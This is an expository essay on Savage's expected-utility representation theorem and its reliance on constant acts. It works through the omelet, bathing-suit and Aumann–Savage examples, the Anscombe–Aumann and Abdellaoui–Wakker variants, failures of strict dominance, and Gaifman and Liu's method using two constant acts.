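# Expected-utility representation theorems without constant acts, and what they require of learned agents

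## Savage's theorem and the acts it assumes

In decision theory, a representation theorem gives conditions on an agent's preferences under which the agent chooses as if it were maximizing some quantity, usually expected utility. The utility of a result is a number for how good it would be. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its results in each way the world might be, each multiplied by the probability that the world is that way. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from preferences among gambles with known odds. The statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972; first edition 1954).

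Savage's derivation requires the agent to rank constant acts, which bring the same outcome however the world turns out. But many outcomes are possible only in some circumstances. For example, a person can arrive by plane only if the plane flies, so no act brings about that outcome in every circumstance. When a constant act is impossible, it is unclear what a preference about it would be, or what behavior could reveal it.

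### States, consequences and acts

A state is a description of everything relevant that the agent does not control. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, describes states as contingencies that the act cannot influence but that determine what it leads to. An event is a set of states. A consequence, or outcome, is what the agent gets from an act in a given state, and Savage allows it to be anything the person could care about, such as money, health, the approval of friends, or the will of God. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act.

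This scheme can represent more decisions than it first appears to. If a cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, the states include that uncertainty. There are then four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. The scheme can also represent a sequence of decisions over time, since Savage treats the choice of a whole plan as a single act.

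The last ingredient is preference. We write f ≽ g when the agent likes act f at least as well as act g, f ≻ g when it likes f strictly better, and f ∼ g when it is indifferent. Savage wanted decisions rather than introspection to settle preferences, at least in principle. Loosely, the agent prefers f to g if it would choose f when those were the only acts available.

In the postulates, (f, E, g) is the act that agrees with f on the event E and with g everywhere else. Combining two acts this way is called cut-and-paste. A constant act has the same consequence in every state, and when a consequence x is written in place of an act, it means the constant act that yields x. So (x, E, y) is a bet that yields x if E occurs and y if it does not.

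### The seven postulates

- P1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its comparisons are transitive. For all acts, f ≽ g or g ≽ f; and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h.
- P2. If two acts agree outside an event, it makes no difference what they agree on there. (f, E, h) ≽ (g, E, h) if and only if (f, E, k) ≽ (g, E, k).
- P3. Learning that an event has occurred does not change how the agent ranks consequences. For any event E that is not null, x ≽ y given E if and only if x ≽ y.
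- P4. The event an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then (x, E, y) ≽ (x, F, y) if and only if (x′, E, y′) ≽ (x′, F, y′).
- P5. The agent is not indifferent to everything. For some consequences, x ≻ y.
- P6. Any consequence, however good or bad, stops mattering to a strict preference once it is confined to a small enough event. If f ≻ g, then for any x one can divide the states into finitely many events E₁, …, Eₙ such that (x, Eᵢ, f) ≻ g and f ≻ (x, Eᵢ, g) for every i.
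- P7. If, given E, the agent likes f at least as well as every consequence that g could yield on E, then it likes f at least as well as g given E. In symbols, if f ≽ g(s) given E for every state s in E, then f ≽ g given E. The same holds with both preferences reversed.

P2 is Savage's formal version of his sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrats were, so he buys it without waiting for the result. P2 also gives meaning to "given E" in the later postulates. The agent prefers f to g given E when it prefers (f, E, h) to (g, E, h), and by P2 the choice of h doesn't matter. An event is null if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event.

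P1 to P5 place conditions on comparisons between acts. P6 also requires a rich supply of events, and a finite set of states can be divided only so finely. Savage defends P6 by arguing that one can always bring in a coin. The possible sequences of n tosses divide the world into 2ⁿ events, and if n is large enough, changing an act on any one of them should make too small a difference to reverse a strict preference.

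### From preferences to probabilities

The first of the derivation's two stages uses P1 to P6 to derive probabilities from bets. In Savage's example, a man has two eggs, one brown and one white. Someone offers him a dollar if he can name an egg that turns out to be good, and promises to exchange both eggs for good ones either way. If he bets on the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely than the white one to be good. Without the exchange, his breakfast would depend on whether the egg he bet on was good, and the dollar might be worth more to him in one case than in the other.

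In general, take two consequences with x ≻ y. The event E is at least as probable for the agent as F when

(x, E, y) ≽ (x, F, y).

P4 makes the answer the same for every such pair of prizes. The resulting ranking of events behaves much as a ranking by probability should. It is complete and transitive, nothing ranks below the empty event, and the event containing all states ranks strictly above it. It is also additive, meaning that if an event D overlaps neither E nor F, then E is at least as probable as F exactly when E-or-D is at least as probable as F-or-D. This follows from P2, because adding D to both events only changes the prize from y to x on D, where the two bets already agreed. Savage compares D to a consolation prize, which should not affect the choice between betting on E and betting on F.

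These properties alone do not produce numbers. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a ranking of the events formed from only five states that has all of them and yet agrees with no probability. P6 closes the gap. Applied to bets, it implies that if E is more probable than F, one can divide the states into events so small that E remains more probable than F enlarged by any one of them. Savage shows that one can then divide the states into n nearly equal parts, for n as large as one likes, where "nearly equal" means that no r of the parts together are more probable than any r + 1 of them. To measure an event E, let k(E, n) be the largest number of parts whose union, for some choice of parts, is no more probable than E. Then

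P(E) = lim k(E, n)/n as n grows.

P is the only probability that agrees with the ranking. It is finitely additive, meaning that if two events cannot both occur, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage does not extend this to infinite collections of events, but his proof does assume that countable unions of events are events. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) later removed that assumption.

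Two constant acts are enough for this stage, one with a better consequence x and one with a worse consequence y. The agent must be able to have either consequence in any state, and cut-and-paste must yield the bets between them.

### From probabilities to utilities

The second stage assigns a utility to every consequence and uses far more acts than the first. Savage first proves that the agent is indifferent between two simple acts (acts with finitely many different consequences) if they give each consequence the same probability, even if different states produce it. The proof turns one act into the other in steps, swapping consequences between equally probable events. Each swap creates an intermediate act that assigns some consequence to a new event, so the proof works only if consequences can be freely reassigned to other events.

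From then on Savage can describe a simple act by a list of consequences x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, which he calls a gamble. He takes it that an act exists for every such list. One obtains it by finding events with the required probabilities and pasting the constant act for xᵢ onto the i-th event. He can then measure utility much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. Pick a better consequence b and a worse one w, and set u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. For any consequence x that ranks between them there is an event E such that

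x ∼ (b, E, w), and then u(x) = P(E).

The utility of x is the probability of winning b at which the agent is indifferent between the bet and having x for certain. If x is better than b, then u(x) = 1/P(E), where E is an event such that b ∼ (x, E, w). Consequences worse than w need a similar adjustment.

It follows that, for all simple acts, f ≽ g if and only if the expected utility of f is at least that of g. The expected utility of f is the sum of P(f yields x) · u(x) over its consequences x. The probability is unique, and the utility is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so any other utility function that represents the same preferences has the form αu + β with α positive. P7 then extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. In a footnote to the second edition, Savage adds that he and Fishburn had found, to his surprise, that the seven postulates imply that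 utility is bounded.

The constant acts enter in the indifference x ∼ (b, E, w). Its left side is an act that yields x in every state. To give every consequence a utility in this way, Savage needs such an act for every consequence, and this is the constant-acts assumption:

For every consequence x there is an act f with f(s) = x in every state s.

Savage's seven postulates do not include the assumption that every consequence has a constant act. P5 supplies only two constant acts, and Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage tacitly assumes the rest when he turns to utility. The omission is easy to miss because his notation already relies on constant acts. He defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between the corresponding constant acts, so "x ≽ y" has no meaning if x has no constant act.

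The postulates cannot make up for the missing constant acts either. Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part I* restates P1 to P6 for an agent that ranks only some of the conceivable acts. In this version, P3 and P4 apply to a consequence only if the agent ranks the constant act for it. P3 and P4 are therefore easier to satisfy for an agent that ranks few constant acts. Such an agent can satisfy all the restated postulates and still lack, for most consequences, the constant acts that the second stage needs.

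### The omelet

The assumption already causes problems in Savage's own introductory example. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet. A sixth egg may be good or rotten, and it will go to waste if the cook doesn't use it. The cook can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
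| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

The constant-acts assumption requires, for each of the six consequences, an act that yields it in both states. One of these acts yields a six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. As Gaifman and Liu observe, the cook would have to make a good omelet out of five good eggs and a bad one. In their later paper they grant that the cook can imagine such a miracle, but they find it excessive to require the cook to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside the real options. The six-egg omelet is a state-tied outcome, meaning that it is possible in only one of the two states.

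Two other requirements on the set of acts are easy to confuse with this one, and the table helps to separate them. Closure under cut-and-paste means that whenever f and g are acts, so is (f, E, g). Savage never states it, though the bets of the first stage depend on it. Applied to the omelet, it turns the three acts into nine, since any entry in the left column can go with any entry in the right. One of the new acts yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash in either case. A cook who cannot see inside the shell cannot carry this out, but each outcome is possible in its state. None of the nine acts is constant, because the two columns have no entry in common.

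The strongest demand is that the agent rank every function from states to consequences. For the omelet there are 6 × 6 = 36 of these, and 27 put at least one outcome in the wrong column. Chu and Halpern attribute this demand to Savage and call it rather strong, since many of the acts are beyond the agent's power and some may be impossible to realize. It implies the other two demands. Conversely, the constant acts and cut-and-paste together generate every simple act, so in a finite problem like this one they give all 36. One can therefore weaken Savage's framework by giving up either of them. Dropping the constant acts but keeping cut-and-paste leaves the nine acts that have every outcome in its correct column.

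Preferences among those nine acts are not enough to determine what the cook believes. Suppose one cook is 90 percent sure that the egg is good. She gives the outcomes in the left column, from top to bottom, utilities of 10, 9 and 5, and those in the right column 0, 5 and 6. Her expected utilities for the three acts are 9, 8.6 and 5.1. A second cook is only 50 percent sure, with utilities of 18, 16.2 and 9 on the left and 0, 1 and 1.2 on the right. His expected utilities are the same as hers for these three acts and for the other six, because the differences in utilities offset the difference in probability. The utilities can be adjusted in the same way for any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

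Two bets with the same prizes, as in Savage's first stage, would tell the cooks apart. Let the better prize be the six-egg omelet and the worse one the ruined eggs. Betting on "good" is the same as breaking the egg into the bowl. Betting on "rotten" yields no omelet if the egg is good and a six-egg omelet if it is rotten. The first cook much prefers the bet on "good", at 9 against 1, while the second is indifferent, at 9 against 9. But nobody can perform the act that the bet on "rotten" describes. Adding coin tosses to the states supplies the small events P6 needs, but it does not help here, because each prize is still available in only one column. Having two prizes available in both columns would help, and Gaifman and Liu's 2018 result shows that for simple acts two such constant acts can replace the full constant-acts assumption.

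### Describing outcomes more thinly or more fully

Describing outcomes differently can make constant acts possible, but P3 may then fail. "An omelet" is possible in both states, even if "a six-egg omelet" is not. Savage discusses a similar case, in which a person must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic and has money for only one. If owning the suit and owning the racket count as consequences, the constant acts exist, since she can own either one wherever the picnic takes place. But P3 fails, because she may prefer the suit overall and the racket once she learns that there will be no water nearby.

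Savage's remedy is to treat the purchases as acts and describe the consequences in full, for example as a refreshing swim with friends or as sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the others swim. This preserves P3 but creates a problem for the constant acts. As Gaifman and Liu remark, for the swim to be available in every state, she would somehow have to enjoy it while sitting on the beach with her racket. A description with too little detail tends to omit features that change the outcome's value from state to state, but adding detail tends to bring in features that exist in only some states. An intermediate description may sometimes satisfy P3 and still allow constant acts. Money is the usual candidate, but the postulates don't guarantee that such a description exists.

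Fishburn stated the difficulty in general form in 1970, as Gaifman and Liu report. Let W(s) be the set of consequences that can occur in state s. For two states s and s′, W(s) and W(s′) may differ or even be disjoint. A constant act for x can exist only if x belongs to W(s) for every s, so if any two of these sets are disjoint, there are no constant acts. The omelet example is such a case. Gaifman and Liu's own example is partly of this kind. A traveler chooses the plane over the train and finds at the airport that there is no flight. The consequence "arrived by plane at such a time" belongs to W(s) only for states in which the plane flies. Every axiom system Fishburn knew of assumed that each W(s) is the whole set of consequences, and he left the search for one without this assumption as an open problem.

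### Representing a learned agent

A learned agent is a system whose policy comes from training. A policy maps what the agent has observed to what it does. Savage counts a whole plan as one act, so a policy can be an act in his sense. We represent such an agent as maximizing expected utility by finding a probability P over states and a utility u over consequences such that the agent takes an available act with the highest expected utility. The agent need not store P or u, or compute with them. Chu and Halpern say that an agent that satisfies the postulates behaves "as if" it had quantified its beliefs and tastes. Savage had human beings in mind but was open to applying the theory to families, corporations and nations.

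Whether a representation is usable depends on which of three aims it is meant to serve. The most modest is to summarize the choices an agent has already made with a single P and u that reproduce them all. Success at this may mean very little. Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation, even an intransitive one, has a representation if one allows generalized kinds of probability, utility, addition and multiplication. Their construction uses each consequence as its own utility and each event as its own probability, so that each act becomes its own expected utility. It fits any behavior because it only restates that behavior in another notation.

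Predicting new choices is a stricter aim, since the P and u that fit the old choices must also correctly predict choices among options not used in the fitting. Savage reads his postulates in two ways, one of which is as a theory of how people decide. He thought them "crude and shallow" for that purpose but practical within limits, and was mainly interested in using them to check his own decisions for consistency. Prediction does not require a unique probability. Someone who attributes the first cook's beliefs to the second will correctly predict everything the second cook does with the nine acts, and will go wrong only when an option offers the same prize in both states, such as a cash bet on the egg.

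The most demanding aim is to state what the agent believes, which requires P to be the agent's own degree of confidence and not just a probability that fits its choices. The available choices must then identify P uniquely, which they do not in the omelet example. Savage meets this condition by having the agent rank acts that join the columns. Even if P is unique, a different formula might describe the same preferences and better match the agent's actual decision process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Savage's theorem does not exclude this, but inference to the best explanation favors reading the probabilities and utilities as the agent's real beliefs and desires. That argument is stronger for an agent whose preferences extend over all of Savage's acts than for one whose choices fit two very different sets of beliefs equally well.

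## The case for keeping constant acts

Without changing any of Savage's postulates, one can defend the constant-acts assumption by describing each outcome so fully that its value no longer depends on the state, and by ranking the resulting impossible acts as thought experiments. Preferences then yield a probability and a utility function, each usable without the other.

### The Aumann–Savage letters

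In his picnic example, Savage describes the outcome more fully, as the afternoon itself rather than the purchase. In 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann sent him a harder case in a letter, which Jacques Drèze published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Baccelli (2015) works through the case in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*.

Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Someone offers him bets on the result to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Baccelli imagines him as a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife might want his estimate before she agrees to it. But his bets also depend on how much he would value money if she died.

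Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving the operation. In one of Baccelli's versions, $x has utility x for him if she lives and √x if she dies, because he would be more cautious without her support. He can bet on her death or on an event that has probability 1/10 and requires her to live, such as a full recovery within a week. For a prize of $100, the bet on a quick recovery has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the bet on her death has 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, the bet on recovery has 0.9 and the bet on her death has 1.5. His preference with the $100 prize implies that he thinks a quick recovery is more probable than her death, but his preference with the $9 prize implies the opposite. This violates P4, so his bets do not produce a consistent ranking of events by probability.

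Baccelli reports that Savage responded by redescribing the outcomes, so that Mr. Smith receiving $100 with his wife alive and receiving $100 with his wife dead are different outcomes. If the better prize is "$100 and she is alive", with utility 100, and the worse one is "$0 and she is alive", with utility 0, then a bet on an event E has expected utility 100 · P(E), which is 50 for her death and 10 for the quick recovery. Any other pair of prizes gives the same order, so P4 holds again. But the bet on her death now pays "$100 and she is alive" in states where she has died.

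Baccelli objects to these impossible acts and also thinks the remedy is too broad. Once every outcome includes the state, no preference can count as state-dependent, although insurance economists routinely let the utility of money depend on health. P3 and P4 also become impossible to test, because both compare outcomes across states. If every outcome specifies whether she lives, every nontrivial application of either postulate involves an impossible act. A defender of Savage can accept this and use P3 and P4 to guide how outcomes are described, adding detail when the postulates seem to fail.

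### Ranking impossible acts

Mr. Smith can rank a bet that returns his wife to him if she dies, even though asking him to do so may seem senseless. He knows how much he would value $100 with his wife alive, and he has an opinion about how probable her death is, so he only needs to combine the two. Savage's theory already relies on other hypothetical preferences, since P6 may require bets on long sequences of coin tosses, most of which nobody will ever offer. Baccelli notes that Karni and Mongin asked in 2000 whether ordinary preferences escape the criticisms usually made of hypothetical ones. For Savage's main purpose, which is to check one's own decisions, an imagined comparison may work as well as a real one.

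This defense works better for a person examining his own preferences than for an observer. Mr. Smith can rank the impossible bet because he already has a probability and a utility to combine, but Savage's theorem is supposed to derive both from the ranking. An observer who sees only choices cannot see how he ranks the impossible bet. Schipper, in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, uses Kenneth Arrow's definition of a state as a description so complete that anyone who knew it would know the consequences of every action. If such a description includes Mrs. Smith's death, an act that yields "she is alive" in that state contradicts it. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *States and Contingencies* that models gain much of their power from states that resolve all uncertainty, but that such states can make preferences unobservable. They propose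 using "contingencies", which may leave some uncertainty unresolved but keep preferences observable, at least in principle.

If we allow the thought experiments, we gain a considerable benefit, which is that we can separate a person's probabilities from their utilities. Mrs. Smith can then combine her husband's probability that the operation will succeed with her own utilities, without adopting his feelings about life as a widower. She could not do this with a model that only predicted his bets.

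### Lotteries with known odds

Francis Anscombe and Aumann published the best-known simplification of Savage's theorem in 1963. In their version, an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds instead of a single outcome. An event such as a horse race determines the state, and then a device such as a roulette wheel determines the prize. The set of states can be finite because the wheel provides the fine gradations of probability that Savage needed infinitely many states to obtain.

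Acts can now be mixed. If f and g are acts and α is between 0 and 1, then αf + (1 − α)g is the act that gives, in each state, the lottery of f with chance α and the lottery of g otherwise. Anscombe and Aumann's approach assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, that they satisfy a continuity condition, and that mixing two acts with a third in the same proportion never reverses their order. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, there is then a function V that represents the preferences and satisfies

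V(αf + (1 − α)g) = αV(f) + (1 − α)V(g).

It follows that V is a sum over states. Fix an act h, and for each of the n states let fₛ be the act that agrees with f in state s and with h elsewhere. Mixing the n acts fₛ in equal shares gives the same act as mixing f and h with weights 1/n and (n − 1)/n. Therefore V(f) equals the sum of the V(fₛ) minus the constant (n − 1)V(h). Each V(fₛ) depends only on what f does in state s, so this is an additive representation, and nothing so far requires a constant act. As HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* explains, the utility function may still differ from state to state, because the agent plays the lottery only after the state has occurred.

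The next axiom, monotonicity, is the first to use constant acts. Under this axiom, the agent weakly prefers act f to act g if, for every state s, it weakly prefers getting f's lottery for s in all states to getting g's lottery for s in all states. This makes the agent rank lotteries the same way in every non-null state. If u is the utility function for constant acts, the utility function in state s must have the form aₛu + bₛ with aₛ ≥ 0, and the probability of s is aₛ divided by the sum of the a coefficients over all states.

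Anscombe and Aumann still assume that preferences over lotteries, including attitudes to risk, don't depend on the state. The cautious Mr. Smith violates this assumption when he chooses between $30 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If his wife lives, he prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 50 against 30 for the sure sum. If she dies, he prefers the sure sum, which has a utility of about 5.5 against 5 for the gamble.

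A husband who would enjoy every dollar half as much without his wife still ranks all lotteries alike in both states, so he passes the test. The method then assigns success a probability of 2/3, although he believes it is 1/2. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, concludes that Savage's axioms exclude only some forms of state-dependent utility. One must also assume that a given outcome has the same utility in every state, and no preference between acts can confirm this. A defender of constant acts can argue for this assumption by describing outcomes fully. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, the state cannot change its value. This argument depends on having the right description, however. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *State-Dependent Utilities* that two equivalent representations of the same preferences can treat different acts as constant.

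### Fewer assumptions about events

Savage's P6 and his assumption about countable unions of events are stronger than necessary. In *Savage for dummies and experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) keep P1 to P5, consider only simple acts, and replace P6 with two weaker conditions.

- Archimedean condition. There is no infinite sequence of non-overlapping, equally probable events that are not null.
- Solvability. Suppose that an act is worse than g when it yields y on an event B, and better than g when it yields a better consequence x on B. Then one can divide B into two parts so that yielding x on one part and y on the other makes the act exactly as good as g.

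To measure probability, Abdellaoui and Wakker choose a small event and use solvability to divide the set of states into pieces that are each as probable as that event, until what remains is less probable than one piece. The Archimedean condition guarantees that this takes finitely many steps. Repeating the process with ever smaller events and counting the pieces gives the probability of any event, much as in Savage's proof.

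Abdellaoui and Wakker measure the utility U(x) as Savage does, by the probability of M at which the agent is indifferent between x and a bet that yields either a good consequence M or a bad one m. They show that this probability is the same within any event that is not null. One can therefore replace an act's outcomes one at a time, putting M on a fraction U(x) of the event where x occurs and m on the rest. The result is an act with only these two outcomes, and its probability of yielding M is the expected utility of the original act. This proof avoids Savage's step of turning acts into lotteries, which Abdellaoui and Wakker consider a detour.

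Their theorem covers cases that Savage's does not. One has finitely many equally probable states and only two levels of utility. A third level would violate solvability. If x is better than y and y is better than z, solvability requires dividing any single state between x and z to match y, but a single state can't be divided. In another of their examples, the states are the rational numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, and the events are finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints.

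Abdellaoui and Wakker still use constant acts. They identify each consequence with the constant act that yields it, and they measure U(x) by comparing a bet with the act that yields x in every state. Their acts also include every way of assigning finitely many consequences to events. Their approach answers the complaint that Savage needs too many events, but the cook in Savage's omelet example still has to rank an act that yields a six-egg omelet even when one of the eggs is rotten.

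### Replacing outcomes with money

Gaifman and Liu consider using money to supply constant acts, since a person can receive $20 whether an egg is good or rotten. In their example, a cook regards some sum as equivalent to a six-egg omelet and could receive that sum if the egg is rotten. They imagine letting him throw out all the eggs and choose a gamble instead, with a dollar amount replacing each entry in Savage's table. They find it unclear what "equivalent" means for someone whose task is to finish the omelet. They also think this approach would sacrifice the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate outcomes that are not sums of money. Someone who must put a price on every outcome before applying the theory has already done most of the evaluation.

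A defender can reply that money is needed only to measure the value of other outcomes. The cook can compare the six-egg omelet with various sums of cash given that the egg is good, and P2 gives this comparison a meaning without requiring an omelet from a rotten egg. The omelet remains an outcome, and the sum he finds equally good measures its value. This answers Gaifman and Liu's second complaint, provided that money is worth the same to him in every state, which is not true of Mr. Smith. But it gives up much of the assumption it was meant to protect, since only the sums of money need constant acts.

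### A conflict with strict dominance

The other objection is to requiring an agent to rank every function from states to outcomes. Savage's postulates do not guarantee strict dominance, the principle that an agent should strictly prefer one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better throughout some non-null event.

Let the states be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's theorem implies that an event can be divided in any proportion. A single state cannot be divided, so each one must have probability zero. The whole set of states can still have probability one because Savage requires only finite additivity. If probabilities also added up over infinite collections of events, the whole set would have probability zero. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundation of statistics, 1954* (Wakker 1993) confirms that Savage's probability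 cannot be countably additive and that his set of states, though infinite, can be countable.

Suppose a constant act pays 1, another act pays 1 + 1/n in state n, and utility equals the payment between 0 and 2. The second act pays more in every state. For any number N, the first N states have total probability zero, so they contribute nothing to its advantage in expected utility. In all later states the advantage is less than 1/N, so the expected advantage is at most 1/N. Since this holds for every N, the expected advantage is zero and the agent is indifferent.

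Whitmeyer (*TANSTAAFE*, 2026) finds a parallel in game theory. Every bounded game with finitely many players has an equilibrium if players may use finitely additive probabilities. But in such an equilibrium, a player can assign probability zero to each strictly dominated action and probability one to the set of all such actions.

In 2026 Shuo Li showed that the example does not depend on one particular choice of probability. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, whose proofs are joint work with Jingni Yang, has two theorems for outcomes that form an interval of real numbers. If there are countably many states, no preference relation satisfies both P1 to P7 and strict dominance. If there are uncountably many, the same holds under the axiom of constructibility, an addition to standard set theory under which every set can be built up in definable stages.

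Both proofs require an event of positive probability that divides into countably many null events, on which one can then place ever smaller improvements. With countably many states, the single states provide the division. With uncountably many, if no such event exists, then every countable union of null events is null. This is possible only if there is a weakly inaccessible cardinal that is either measurable or no larger than the number of real numbers. The axiom of constructibility rules out measurable cardinals and makes the number of real numbers the smallest uncountable cardinal, which is not weakly inaccessible, so the event must exist.

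Li relates this to a common argument in AI safety, that capable agents will come to maximize expected utility because agents that do not will accept dominated options. If the argument rests on Savage's theorem with all acts included, it needs a separate reason to think that expected-utility maximizers avoid dominated options. Li calls the implications for AI speculative and adds that indifference between the two acts does not by itself make an agent exploitable.

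*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists five ways to block the construction: countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, or a restriction on the acts, the consequences or the states. Restricting the acts to simple ones is enough. Let f and g be simple acts, with f at least as good as g everywhere and better throughout an event A that is not null. Together they produce only finitely many pairs of outcomes, so A divides into finitely many events A₁, …, Aₖ, on each of which f yields some xᵢ and g some yᵢ with u(xᵢ) > u(yᵢ). By finite additivity, at least one of these events has positive probability. The expected utility of f therefore exceeds that of g by at least

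P(Aᵢ) · (u(xᵢ) − u(yᵢ)) > 0.

In the example with 1 + 1/n, by contrast, there are infinitely many different improvements, each confined to a null event.

A defender of Savage can therefore keep a constant act for every consequence and give up acts with infinitely many outcomes, as Abdellaoui and Wakker do. Li's alternative repair, which limits the events and requires countable additivity, also keeps the constant acts. Either way, the agent no longer ranks every function from states to consequences. Li regards this as a real loss for a theory of general intelligence, because on this view a general intelligence should be able to evaluate any act.

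## Two constant acts and finite-valued acts

A theorem that covers only acts with finitely many outcomes (simple acts) can still require the agent to rank impossible acts. In both *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) and Abdellaoui and Wakker's theorem, the agent ranks only simple acts, but these include a constant act for every outcome. Gaifman and Liu argued in 2015 that two constant acts are enough for an agent who ranks only simple acts, provided the agent prefers one to the other.

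Gaifman and Liu compare a state-tied outcome, in the states where it can occur, with bets between the two constant acts. They derive probabilities as in Savage's theorem. The utilities are less secure, because the postulates allow an outcome without a constant act to be worth more in some states than in others. The 2015 version accommodates this by letting utility depend on the event. The 2018 version assigns each outcome a single utility, which requires a further axiom that they do not state.

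### Measuring an omelet with cash bets

Suppose the two cooks from the omelet example may also throw out all the eggs and take cash. One such act pays $20 whether the sixth egg is good or rotten, and another pays $0 in either state, so both sums have constant acts. Let $20 have utility 10 and $0 have utility 0 for both cooks in either state, on the same scales as before.

The probabilities come first. The second cook is indifferent between winning $20 if the egg is good and winning $20 if it is rotten, which alone shows that he thinks the two equally likely. The first cook prefers the bet on "good", which shows only that she thinks it more likely than not. Measuring her confidence requires finer events, such as the outcomes of a spinner unrelated to the egg. She is indifferent between betting on a good egg and betting that the spinner will stop in a region covering 90 percent of the dial.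 Savage's first stage generalizes this method. Gaifman and Liu add that one cannot tell from a single act whether it is constant in the sense the theory requires. The agent must also rank the two constant acts the same way given any event that is not null.

The next step matches acts to bets. As before, let b be the better constant outcome and w the worse one, with u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0, and take any act f that the agent ranks between them. A bet (b, E, w) gets better as E becomes more probable, so for some α, f is better than every bet with a probability below α and worse than every bet with a probability above it. Let E be an event with probability α. If f were strictly better than (b, E, w), then by P6 f would still be better after a slight enlargement of E raised the bet's probability above α, contradicting the choice of α. Shrinking E slightly rules out the opposite preference similarly.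 Therefore f ∼ (b, E, w), and U(f) = P(E). This argument doesn't require constant acts for the outcomes of f.

To find the utility of a single outcome x, take an event A on which some act yields x. Let (x, A, w) be the act that yields x on A and w elsewhere, even if x has no constant act of its own. If (x, A, w) ∼ (b, E, w), then

u(x) = P(E) / P(A).

The first act has expected utility P(A) · u(x) and the bet has expected utility P(E), so dividing P(E) by P(A) gives u(x), provided A is not null. Gaifman and Liu call an outcome feasible if some act yields it on an event that is not null, and their method applies to all feasible outcomes.

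The table applies the method to the cooks, with $20 as b and $0 as w.

| Outcome | State | Probability of the matching bet (both cooks) | Utility for the first cook | Utility for the second cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-egg omelet | Good | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Good | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Good | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| No omelet, five good eggs lost | Rotten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
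| Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Rotten | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Five-egg omelet | Rotten | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The cooks agree on every matching bet, as they did on the ranking of the nine acts. They differ only once we divide by the probability of the state, which we get from the cash bets. This probability is 0.9 or 0.1 for the first cook, depending on the state, and 0.5 for the second.

It remains to show that the values add up. Breaking the egg into the saucer should match a bet with probability 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86, and it does, because its expected utility was 8.6 on the earlier scale. Gaifman and Liu omit the general proof as straightforward. Suppose that every outcome of f has a utility between 0 and 1, and that f yields x on A. One can then choose the matching event E inside A. By P2, replacing x on A with the bet on E doesn't change the value of the act, whatever f yields elsewhere.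 Doing this for each outcome converts f into a bet on several disjoint events, whose probabilities add up to the expected utility of f.

### Why only simple acts

This proof makes one replacement for each outcome, so it covers only acts with finitely many outcomes. Savage used P7 to extend his theorem to other acts, but P7 compares an act with the constant act for each outcome of another act, and most of those constant acts are missing here. Gaifman and Liu think that a modified P7 might work, but they leave the question open.

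Gaifman and Liu do not think this loses much. Savage had considered the argument that finitely many outcomes are always enough in practice, since one can round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and almost nobody expects to live for a thousand years. He rejected it because it would also make infinite sets irrelevant to all of applied mathematics. They reply that Savage's theory has a philosophical purpose, and that he put philosophy before convenience when he declined to require countable additivity, which applied mathematicians routinely assume. In their view, a theory of decision needs to cover choices among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes in total.

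In 2015, Gaifman and Liu extended their formula to some acts with countably many outcomes. They require the sum of probabilities times utilities to converge, but they allow the probability to be only finitely additive. With such a probability, the extension needs a further condition. Suppose an act yields a different outcome on each of the events E₁, E₂, E₃, ..., which together cover all the states and have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... These probabilities add up to only 1/2, which finite additivity permits. If each outcome is exactly as good as $20, the formula gives the act the same value as an even chance of $20. Yet an agent can satisfy P1 to P6 and be indifferent between this act and $20 for sure.

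### Outcomes better than the better constant act

The second cook's six-egg omelet has a utility of 1.8, so he prefers it to $20. The matching bet has probability 0.9, but the egg is good with probability only 0.5, so the matching event cannot fit inside the event where the omelet occurs. This is not a problem in the 2015 paper, where the matching event may lie anywhere among the states.

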